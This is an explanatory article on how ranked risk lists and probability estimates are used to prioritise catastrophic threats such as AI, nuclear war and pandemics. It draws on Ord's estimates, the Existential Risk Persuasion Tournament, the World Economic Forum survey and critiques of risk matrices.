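# Ranked risk lists and probability estimates in setting priorities among catastrophes

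## What a ranked list and a probability estimate each tell you

Governments, foundations and research institutes use ranked risk lists and probability estimates to decide how to prioritize scarce attention and money among threats that could kill very large numbers of people, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and asteroid impacts. A ranked risk list puts threats in order of importance without giving probabilities. A probability estimate gives the chance that a defined event happens by a defined date, such as a 1% chance that a nuclear war kills a billion people before 2100.

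Decisions differ in how precise an estimate they need. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) distinguishes prediction, prioritisation and coordination. An insurer setting a premium has to predict, so it needs an accurate figure. An official choosing between two threats may need to know only which is more probable. Groups that want to work together often need even less precision, such as an upper bound that nobody disputes.

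Two years later, the same two researchers and a third colleague took a firmer line. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argue that prioritising research and trading one risk against another require numbers. Much of the argument over ranks and probabilities depends on which of these views is right, because a ranked list is adequate only if order is enough to set priorities.

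### What each format contains

An unranked list includes the threats its compilers thought worth naming, but it doesn't show which matter more. A ranked list puts them in order. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), for example, over 1,300 experts judged the severity of 33 global risks. A ranking shows which risks were judged more severe, but not by how much. The first risk could be slightly more severe than the second, or a thousand times more severe.

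Banded lists add a rough idea of size. The compilers sort threats into ranges, such as 1% to 10%, and treat threats in the same range as tied. A risk matrix is a grid that sorts threats into bands of both likelihood and impact. Words can stand for the bands. Rowe and Beard cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very unlikely" for probabilities from 0 to 10%.

Probability estimates show both how risks rank by likelihood and how likely each one is. People write them as percentages or in the 1-in-X format, in which 0.5% is "1 in 200". Multiplying an event's probability by the harm it would do gives the expected loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, analysts commonly count that harm in deaths.

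### A worked example with invented figures

P, Q and R are imaginary threats, and all the figures for them are invented. Each either strikes before 2100 at a single fixed size or does not strike at all.

| Threat | Chance before 2100 | Deaths if it strikes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Q | 0.5% | 8 billion | 40 million |
| R | 20% | 10 million | 2 million |

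Ranked by expected loss, the three risks are P, Q and R. A reader who sees only this ranking cannot tell that P and Q are nearly equal, or that R's expected loss is at most a twentieth of either one's. An official could follow the ranking by giving half the budget to P, a third to Q and a sixth to R. R would then receive a third as much money as P, although its expected loss is a twenty-fifth of P's.

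The list also doesn't show how secure each place is. If the chance of P were 3.9% instead of 5%, Q would lead, so an error of just over one percentage point is enough to change the top of the list. But even a large error in the probability of R would leave it last, because if R were certain to strike, its expected loss would still be 10 million deaths, a quarter of Q's.

The size of the risks matters again when the official decides how to spend money. Halving the chance of R would avert 1 million expected deaths, as would cutting the chance of P from 5% to 4.9%. The better use of money depends on what each would cost, which neither a ranked list nor a probability estimate includes, but an official who has the expected losses can at least make the comparison.

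Probability ranges would recover part of this. Suppose the analyst will commit only to ranges a factor of ten wide: 1% to 10% for P, 0.1% to 1% for Q and 10% to 100% for R. Multiplying by the deaths each would cause gives expected deaths of 10 to 100 million for P, 8 to 80 million for Q and 1 to 10 million for R. The analyst does not have to defend the figure of 5%, and the official can still see that P and Q are too close to separate and that R lies almost entirely below them.

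Everything so far assumes that expected deaths are the right measure. Ranking by likelihood alone gives the order R, P, Q, while ranking by number of deaths gives Q, P, R. Rowe and Beard object to ranking by worst outcome because it ignores likelihood and cannot separate extinction threats from one another, since any extinction of humanity is presumably as bad as any other. Q would kill nearly everyone alive, so someone who also counts the generations that would never be born will put it far ahead of P. Whether to count them is a value judgement that better probability estimates cannot settle. A list without a stated criterion is therefore hard to interpret.

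### What a probability means for an event that has never happened

When events repeat, researchers can estimate their probability by counting past cases. Beard and colleagues list asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions among the hazards whose annual probability researchers have estimated from the historical record. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and there cannot be any as long as people exist to count them.

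Philosophers call the wider difficulty the "problem of the single case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates it with a coin tossed only once. The frequency of heads is then either 0 or 1, however fair or biased the coin is. Equating probability with frequency makes little sense for a single toss, and none of the catastrophes discussed here has a long series of trials.

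Most researchers in the field use subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly a person expects an event. Betting is one way to give the number a definite meaning. A person's probability for an event is 2% if they regard 2 cents as the fair price, for buyer and seller alike, of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, so the usual solution is to ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone bets.

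Subjective probabilities still have to follow the rules of probability. Someone whose probabilities break these rules will regard as fair a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Under these rules, the chance of extinction by 2050 cannot exceed the chance by 2100, and an event that kills at least 8 billion people cannot be more probable than one that kills at least 1 billion.

But consistency is a weak test. One person can put extinction this century at 90% and another at 0.0001% without either breaking the rules of probability. A long record of forecasts and outcomes would show which of two weather forecasters was more accurate, but there is no such record for extinction.

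### How people produce and summarise the numbers

Elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing judgements, usually numerical ones, from people. Many well-known estimates were made with hardly any structure. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century, which Rowe and Beard class as an individual's best guess. Surveys collect many such guesses. The Delphi method adds rounds in which participants see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, then revise their own answers.

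The purpose of an estimate matters as much as the method used to produce it. According to Rowe and Beard, Martin Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war because he believed more people would take a lower figure seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern chose an extinction probability that would give the highest discount rate he thought defensible. The discount rate is the rate at which economists reduce the weight of future welfare. It is therefore a mistake to quote either figure as a sincere forecast.

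One can ask domain experts, who specialize in a particular threat such as nuclear war, pandemics or AI, superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, or both. Both groups took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated long-run risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

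Groups rarely agree, so whoever publishes the results has to summarise them. The usual summary is the median, the middle answer when all are put in order of size. A few extreme answers barely move it, whereas one very high answer can pull up an ordinary average. The choice of summary can matter a good deal. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published six members' probabilities for AI in a set of estimates for potential precursors of existential risk: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their median is 13% and their ordinary average 17%. The group's own summary is 9.7%, a geometric average, which gives low answers more weight. All three summaries are correct, but none shows that the highest answer was forty times the lowest.

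### Why the outcome and the end date matter

A threat such as nuclear war has no single probability, because it can come in many sizes. Seth Baum makes this point in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues. The probability of a catastrophe is the probability that the harm will pass some threshold, so it depends on the threshold chosen. Analysts therefore have to study the aftermath of a war or an eruption as well as the chance that one occurs.

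In the XPT, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that humanity died out or fell below 5,000 people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that nothing in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades.

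The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons and AI in opposite orders for catastrophe and extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute that ran the tournament, gives their median forecasts for 2100. Nuclear weapons came first for catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13% for AI, while AI came first for extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074% for nuclear weapons. A list that simply put either risk above the other would match these forecasts for only one of the two outcomes.

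End dates have a similar effect. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. They considered nuclear catastrophe fifty times as probable as AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as probable by 2100. They gave their last answers in October 2022, so these figures don't reflect later developments in AI. A risk list that covers "the coming years" can therefore differ from one that covers the century, even if the same people compile both.

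Comparisons between sources also go wrong when the estimates cover different events or periods. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Ord's estimate runs to 2120 and covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes more than extinction. These differences explain some of the gap, though probably not a factor of twenty-six. Ord also warned that his figures were meant only to give "the right order of magnitude", in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

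P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is especially unclear because people often state it without a date or definition. Two people who both answer "10%" may be answering different questions.

Estimates also depend on what people are expected to do. Beard and colleagues generally read them as "business as usual" figures, which assume that efforts to reduce a risk will continue at roughly their present level. If a warning leads people to do more, the probability may fall below the estimate.

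### Three positions and four questions

Some people want explicit probabilities. They argue that limited money requires comparing the sizes of risks, and that others can check or dispute a stated number. Others prefer ranked lists, or at least reject the numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), but accept that governments must prioritise.

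Some people want something between a ranked list and a single probability that still conveys the size of a risk. They propose bands, ranges, or the pair of numbers that evidence theory calls Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is the total weight minus the evidence against it. If 0.1 of the weight supports a claim, 0.6 counts against it and 0.3 is undecided, Belief is 0.1 and Plausibility is 0.4.

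Four questions divide the three positions:

- Do long-run probabilities carry information? Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field where that feedback comes slowly.
- How far does the way of asking produce the answer? If the wording of a question or the response format can shift an estimate by a large factor, part of the number reflects the questionnaire.
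- How do audiences read each format? A figure meant as a rough guide may look precise to a minister, and a ranking may suggest even steps between threats that are nowhere near evenly spaced.
- Does either format change decisions? Baum argues that quantifying a risk matters only where the result affects what somebody does. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

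## The case for explicit probabilities

People who want explicit probabilities usually accept that the figures are rough, but they think a rough figure is more useful than a rank. Researchers can compare and dispute the figures, and they can score forecasts once they see the outcomes. There is also a mathematical argument that sorting threats into bands such as "medium" and "high" can put them in the wrong order.

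### Ord's estimates

The best-known figures are in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which estimates the chance that each of eleven threats would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Threat | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen threats of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other threats of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
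| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All threats together | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI that pursues goals humanity does not share. The "other" threats of human origin include nanotechnology and permanent dystopias.

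A ranked list would not show that Ord considers engineered pandemics over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, or that his last two risks, asteroids and exploding stars, differ by a factor of a thousand.

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, asked Ord how seriously people should take his figures. He replied that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a book about these risks and describe them only in words. A "serious" risk might be one in a million, like the risk of dying on a drive to the shops, which is still a reason to wear a seatbelt, or it might be far higher. Ord kept his personal guesses, which are in the table, apart from the scientific figures in the chapters. The scientific figures are ones that specialists would defend, such as the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth.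 His guesses also allow for things nobody has measured, such as whether people could survive the impact on stockpiled food.

Some of the estimates have parts that a critic can dispute separately. Ord put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%. Multiplying the two gives his 10% estimate for AI.

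Ord estimated the risk of extinction from natural threats using humanity's survival record, an argument that can't be made with ranks. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower, and Ord concludes that it is below about 1 in 2,000 per century.

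Probabilities can also be combined into a total. If the eleven threats are independent, the table implies a total risk of about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Ord's estimate assumes that people will respond to the dangers. If the world continues to mostly ignore them, his figure is about 1 in 3. A ranked list could have the same order under both assumptions, so its readers would not see that Ord expects human effort to remove about half the risk.

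Publishing the figures made it easier to disagree with them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions why "other environmental damage", which includes overpopulation and the loss of species, should be ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics. It also argues that Ord is too confident for this subject when he says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. One reader replied that the factor of three may come from rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by at most a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16, so "within a factor of three" and "the right order of magnitude" are nearly the same claim.

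Rounding has a cost, though, which became clear when Ord returned to the subject in *The Precipice Revisited* in February 2024. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He judged that nuclear risk had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine, a likely new arms race and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. His assessment of pandemics and AI was mixed.

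But Ord gave no new figures. The old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. Nuclear war and climate change had both been put at 1 in 1,000, so the revision implies that nuclear war now ranks above climate change. Here the ranking was more informative than the published probabilities, which still show the two risks as equal.

### A shared starting point for argument

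Ord's table contains one person's opinions. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, helped run the XPT partly because nobody had systematically asked a large group about the same set of risks. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, asked him why such forecasts matter.

Karger answered that policy debates already depend on unstated probabilities. People who testify to Congress about AI risks assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely say how large. Karger wants a "reference set of probabilities" from experts and accurate forecasters. Both groups might be wrong, but others could then say how far their own estimates differ and why. Rodriguez similarly pointed out that someone who calls AI risk "high" may mean 2%, which is high given the consequences, or 40%, or even 80%.

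Karger compares estimates of existential risk with inflation forecasts. Since the 1960s, economists have regularly surveyed professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment, so they can track how expectations change. Similar surveys of existential risk would show whether experts are becoming more worried. The comparison holds only in part, because economists can also check inflation forecasts against actual inflation, and nobody can do this for extinction by 2100.

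Some of the benefit also came from the definitions rather than the numbers. Karger's team spent about six months defining the events, including about three pages on what counts as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Before that, "AI risk" in the literature could mean anything from annoyance to extinction. People who compile ranked lists could define threats just as carefully, but they rarely have to, because a vague threat can still be ranked, whereas a probability is hard to interpret unless the event is clear.

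### How much accuracy forecasts lose when people round them

Researchers can measure the accuracy of numerical forecasts, usually with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A single score means little, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but over hundreds of forecasts researchers can check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. A ranked list of threats is much harder to score, because the order may have been right even if the third threat strikes and the first does not.

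Scoring allows a direct test of whether precise numbers are better than words. Critics of precision usually object that world politics is too complex for it, so the difference between 60% and 70% is only noise. Rounding might even help by stopping overconfident people from giving extreme answers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests.

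They replaced each numerical forecast with the midpoint of the band that a verbal scale would have put it in. With three bands (low, medium and high confidence), for instance, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the scores became.

| Scale | All forecasters, mean | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
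| Seven official intelligence terms | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Rounding made forecasts less accurate on every scale, but for most people, rounding to seven well-chosen terms reduced accuracy very little. Rounding to three bands reduced it much more, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

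A few questions can dominate the very large average losses for superforecasters, so the median is a better guide to the typical loss. Suppose a superforecaster gives 1% to an event that does not happen, for a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding to the middle of the lowest of three bands changes the forecast to 16.7% and the score to 0.028, about 280 times worse, although both forecasts were good.

Making fine distinctions between probabilities does not seem to require rare talent. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that people whose precision improved their forecasts tended to have training in probability and to update their forecasts often. Education, numeracy and cognitive ability did not predict who benefited from precision.

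For catastrophic risks, the bottom of the probability scale matters most. When Friedman and colleagues examined each of the seven equal bands separately, rounding in the lowest band, from 0 to 14%, made superforecasters' median score 32.2% worse. It made the median score for all forecasters 0.5% better, so the evidence that precision helps with improbable events comes from superforecasters.

The test also provides little evidence about century-long forecasts. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether precision helps over many years. The probabilities were also not as small as most of Ord's. The finest scale that Friedman and colleagues discuss uses whole percentage points, on which seven of Ord's eleven threats would round to 0%. The results refute the general claim that subjective numbers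 add only noise, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of existential risk in particular.

### How bands can put threats in the wrong order

In qualitative ranking, analysts usually rate each threat as low, medium or high on several factors and then combine the ratings. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, uses an example from a 2005 article by Cox, Babayev and Huber to show how this can go wrong.

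The example compares two agents that a bioterrorist might use. Each has a score from 1 to 6 on three factors, such as how easy it is to obtain, how easily it spreads and how badly it harms people. Scores of 1 and 2 are "low", 3 and 4 are "medium", and 5 and 6 are "high".

| Agent | Scores | Labels | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 6 | medium, medium, high | 12 | 54 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | medium, medium, medium | 12 | 64 |

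Agent A is the greater threat judging by the labels, the two agents are equal if the factors are added, and B is the greater threat if they are multiplied. (Rozell's article misprints A's product as 36, but this does not change the ranking.) Multiplication is the natural rule when the harm depends on every factor. For example, an agent that cannot spread at all will not cause an epidemic, however deadly it is.

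The labels mislead because they hide some differences and exaggerate others. B scores higher than A on two factors, but 3 and 4 are both "medium", so the labels show neither difference. A scores higher on one factor, and the labels show that difference because it crosses a boundary. Moving the boundaries would fix this pair but cause the same problem for another. Rozell concludes that no qualitative ranking that preserves order can avoid such inconsistencies unless each label stands for exactly one value.

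This result counts against rankings built from banded ratings, but not against ranking itself. If analysts multiply the underlying scores and publish only the order, with B first, their list is correct. Rozell advises using a very simple numerical model or, failing that, the informal judgement of experts. Informal judgement produces no probabilities, but nobody will mistake it for a calculation.

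Some analysts try to make the labels more precise by numbering them and multiplying the numbers. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that such numbers show only order, like places in a race. Third place is not three times first place, and the product of two places has no clear meaning.

The numbers assigned to the labels can even decide which threat ranks higher. Krisper lists several ways of numbering five labels from "very low" to "very high", including 1 to 5 and 0 to 4. Suppose one threat has very low likelihood and very high impact, as many catastrophes do, and another is rated "low" on both. Numbered from 1, the catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the other threat 2 × 2 = 4. Numbered from 0, the catastrophe scores 0 × 4 = 0 and the other threat 1 × 1 = 1, so the catastrophe drops from first to second.

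Krisper also repeats an example of Cox's about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The second would get a higher severity rating because each spill is larger, so it would rank as the greater risk. But the first leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the second.

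### Why a risk matrix can do worse than chance

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) extends the criticism to the risk matrix. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Different users can also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because placing an uncertain harm in a band requires judgment.

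Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, that is, when more severe threats tend to be less likely. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood and severity into two bands each, with the boundary at one half, and measures severity as a fraction of the worst possible harm. A threat is "low" if it is in the lower band on both measures, "high" if it is in the upper band on both, and "medium" otherwise.

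| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The threat with the lowest rating has the largest expected loss. The same reversal occurs for every combination of likelihood and severity that adds up to 0.75, as all three rows do. Threats near the middle of the range fall just short of both boundaries and get a "low" rating, although their expected losses are above 0.125. Threats near either end cross one boundary and get a "medium" rating, although their expected losses are below 0.125. An official who always treats the "medium" threat as the larger one will therefore be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

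The matrix would do much better if severe threats also tended to be likely, because most threats would then be clearly low or clearly high. But Rozell notes that in assessments of terrorism, the most harmful attacks are often the least likely. The same pattern is probably common among catastrophes. XPT participants, for example, thought the death of a tenth of humanity much more likely than extinction. Rozell adds that analysts rarely know how severity and likelihood are correlated, so they usually cannot tell whether their own matrix is harmful.

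### Threats of very different sizes in the same cell

A matrix also hides differences between threats that share a cell. Suppose its lowest likelihood band is "under 1%" and its highest impact band is "10 million deaths or more". A threat with a 0.3% chance of killing 1 billion people would get the same rating as one with a 0.01% chance of killing 10 million. The expected loss from the first is 3 million lives, 3,000 times the expected loss of 1,000 from the second.

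Cox calls this "range compression". It is worst in the top band for impact and the bottom band for likelihood, because those bands have no natural limit, and global catastrophes belong in both. Verbal scales have a similar problem. The lowest term on the official US intelligence scale, "remote", covers probabilities up to 5%. Every threat in Ord's table except AI would be "remote", from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 to exploding stars at 1 in a billion. An analyst could add narrower bands at the extremes, but would need at least a rough probability estimate for each threat to choose the right band.

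### Why money should follow the reduction it buys

Even a correct ranking of threats does not show where money would do the most good. Suppose an official has $100 million to spend on one of two threats. The money would reduce the larger threat's expected loss of 1,000,000 lives by 0.1%, or 1,000 lives, and the smaller threat's expected loss of 50,000 lives by 10%, or 5,000 lives.

| | Larger threat | Smaller threat |
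|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1,000,000 lives | 50,000 lives |
| Reduction from $100 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Lives saved on average | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per life saved | $100,000 | $20,000 |

The official does five times as much good by spending the money on the threat that is one-twentieth the size. Cox argues more generally that people cannot allocate resources effectively from the categories in a risk matrix. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, says a manager instead needs a measure of the risk, the reduction each option would bring and the cost of each option. The manager can then choose the largest reduction that the budget allows.

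A ranked list shows only that one threat in this example is larger than the other. The official also needs to know that it is twenty times larger. From that ratio, the official can work out that the larger threat deserves the money only if $100 million would reduce it by more than 0.5%. Without the ratio, even an official who knows both percentage reductions cannot tell which option saves more lives.

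But probabilities aren't enough either, because somebody has to estimate the 0.1% and the 10% separately, and those estimates may be just as uncertain as the probabilities. An official could also rank the options, instead of the threats, by how many lives each would save per dollar. That list would give the right answer here, though making it would normally require doing the arithmetic first.

The probabilities don't have to be very accurate for this purpose. If the expected loss from the larger threat were three times the estimate, the error that Ord allows for, the money would save 3,000 lives there, and the smaller threat would still be the better choice. If the estimate for the smaller threat were also three times too high, the money would save only about 1,700 lives there, and the larger threat would be the better choice. An order-of-magnitude estimate is therefore enough for some decisions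 but not others, and the official can find out which by trying different figures.

The search for asteroids is a case where a low rank was a poor guide to spending. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord put the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers now think they have found all four asteroids of this size that come near the Earth, and none will hit it in the next hundred years. Ord puts the remaining risk at about a hundredth of the average. The search showed there was no immediate need to deflect an asteroid of this size, and it was cheap enough for one country to pay for most of it. Asteroids would have been near the bottom of a ranked list both before and after the search.

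Wall adds that probabilities and losses are not enough without the decision-maker's preferences. In an example about earthquake damage, the same cost forecast is a significant or insignificant risk depending on what costs the decision-maker regards as normal. Expected loss of life also involves such a judgement, because it treats a certain loss of 1,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 billion as equally bad.

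### When an order may be enough

Many risk managers defend the matrix. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix on its own, which they rarely do. A matrix gets people in a workshop talking and helps them agree on which risks need attention. Choosing what to spend money on is the risk manager's job. A risk in the top ten needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth.

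This is a reasonable defence of the matrix as an aid to discussion. But Talbot concedes much of the argument about money by recommending that people use the matrix together with a numerical estimate of each remedy's costs and benefits. Talbot's example is a leaking pipe that might cause somebody to slip. The risk is low, but a plumber would cost so little that the repair is probably worth making.

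How much a threat's rank matters depends on the gaps in probability between threats. In Ord's table, the third and fourth threats have probabilities of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50, so treating them alike would do little harm. The fifth has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a twentieth of the fourth's, so treating those two alike would be a serious mistake.

A ranking is most useful when the gaps are so large that no plausible error could reverse it. Ord considers AI 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to cause an existential catastrophe. Even if his estimate for AI were a hundred times too high and his estimate for impacts a hundred times too low, AI would still be ten times as likely. Someone who only wants to know which danger is bigger does not need the figures. Small differences in probability may also matter little for a threat's general priority. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that a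 reader who put the risk from AI at 1 in 100 should still see it as a key global priority.

The order is much less secure at the top of the table. Ord's estimate for AI is about three times the estimate for engineered pandemics, and Ord says that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If the AI estimate were three times too high, or the pandemic estimate three times too low, the two risks would be about equal. If both errors were present, engineered pandemics would rank first.

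## The case for ranking threats without probabilities

Ord's ranking of threats follows from his probability estimates, but most published lists aren't based on such estimates. Their compilers ask people how serious each threat is, or judge it themselves, and publish the resulting order.

### How the World Economic Forum makes its list

The *Global Risks Report* is probably the most widely read list of this kind. Its publisher, the World Economic Forum, is the Swiss organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders. For the 2026 edition, the Forum surveyed people in business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302, discarding duplicates and any completed in under two minutes.

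The Forum chose the 33 risks, though respondents could suggest others. They range from infectious diseases and armed conflict to inflation and online harms. Each could damage a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, a much lower bar than the XPT's definition of catastrophe.

For 2026, each survey respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale, and the Forum counted the votes. For the next two years and the next ten, 1,105 respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of the risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked them by average rating. The table shows the rankings of seven of the 33 risks. "Geoeconomic confrontation" means the use of sanctions, trade rules and supply chains as weapons.

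| Risk | 2026 (share of votes) | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st (18%) | 1st | 19th |
| Armed conflict between states | 2nd (14%) | 5th | 12th |
| Extreme weather | 3rd (8%) | 4th | 1st |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21st (1%) | 26th | 2nd |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd (1%) | 28th | 20th |
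| Infectious diseases | 26th (1%) | 27th | 22nd |

AI rises from 30th on the two-year list to 5th on the ten-year list, the largest climb of any risk. The World Economic Forum interprets the low two-year ranking to mean that respondents see the harm as fairly distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the 2026 list, where AI came eighth. The counting method may explain the difference. About 50 of 1,302 votes were enough for eighth place, so a small group of very worried people could put AI there. The two-year list averages everyone's ratings, including those of people who thought the risk slight.

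Weapons of mass destruction came 28th on the two-year list, nineteen places below pollution. Few people can believe that pollution would do more harm in two years than a nuclear war, so respondents were presumably allowing for the chance that no such war happens. The survey question doesn't cover likelihood separately, but the answers seem to reflect it. Respondents to an earlier edition rated likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 to 5, according to *Global Risks Landscape 2017* from Zurich, an insurer that has long worked with the Forum. A reader could see whether a threat ranked high because it was probable or because it was severe.

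A threat's rank also depends on how the other threats change. Armed conflict falls from 5th on the two-year list to 12th on the ten-year list, but respondents did not expect it to become less severe. They expected severity to fall only for geoeconomic confrontation, and to rise for most other risks. The World Economic Forum had the same problem when it compared 2026 with the previous year. Most environmental risks had dropped down the two-year list, which could have meant only that other worries had grown. The Forum had to use the severity scores to show that concern about the environment had declined.

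The choice of respondents matters too. Every answer counted equally, and 38% of the respondents worked in business, against 24% in universities and 10% in government. Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) found that scientists rated global risks higher than people in business did, for both likelihood and impact. Such a difference need not change the ranking. If scientists rated every risk one point higher, the two groups would produce the same list, and readers could not tell from it that one group was more worried.

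### Bostrom's catalogue

Some lists come from one person's judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted threats to humanity's whole future into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach their potential. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable, and in a "whimper" the things people value slowly disappear. Within each group he ranked the threats roughly by how probable he thought they were. His order for bangs was:

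1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accident in a particle accelerator
9. Natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

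Bostrom offered his ranking more as a basis for discussion than as a set of firm claims. People can dispute a list that gives no probabilities, at least where it misplaces a threat. Bostrom, for example, included asteroids but left out supervolcanoes as too unlikely, while Ord considers supervolcanoes a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids and comets.

The comparison is harder for AI. Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, below nuclear war, whereas Ord put the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. But Bostrom also listed flawed superintelligence second among the shrieks, because an AI with the wrong goals might spoil the future without killing everybody. A reader could add probabilities for the two outcomes to get a total for AI but can't add ranks, so his lists don't show where AI stands overall.

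Bostrom did indicate how much probabilities differed when he compared whole groups of threats. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs. He also wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%.

### A statement without figures

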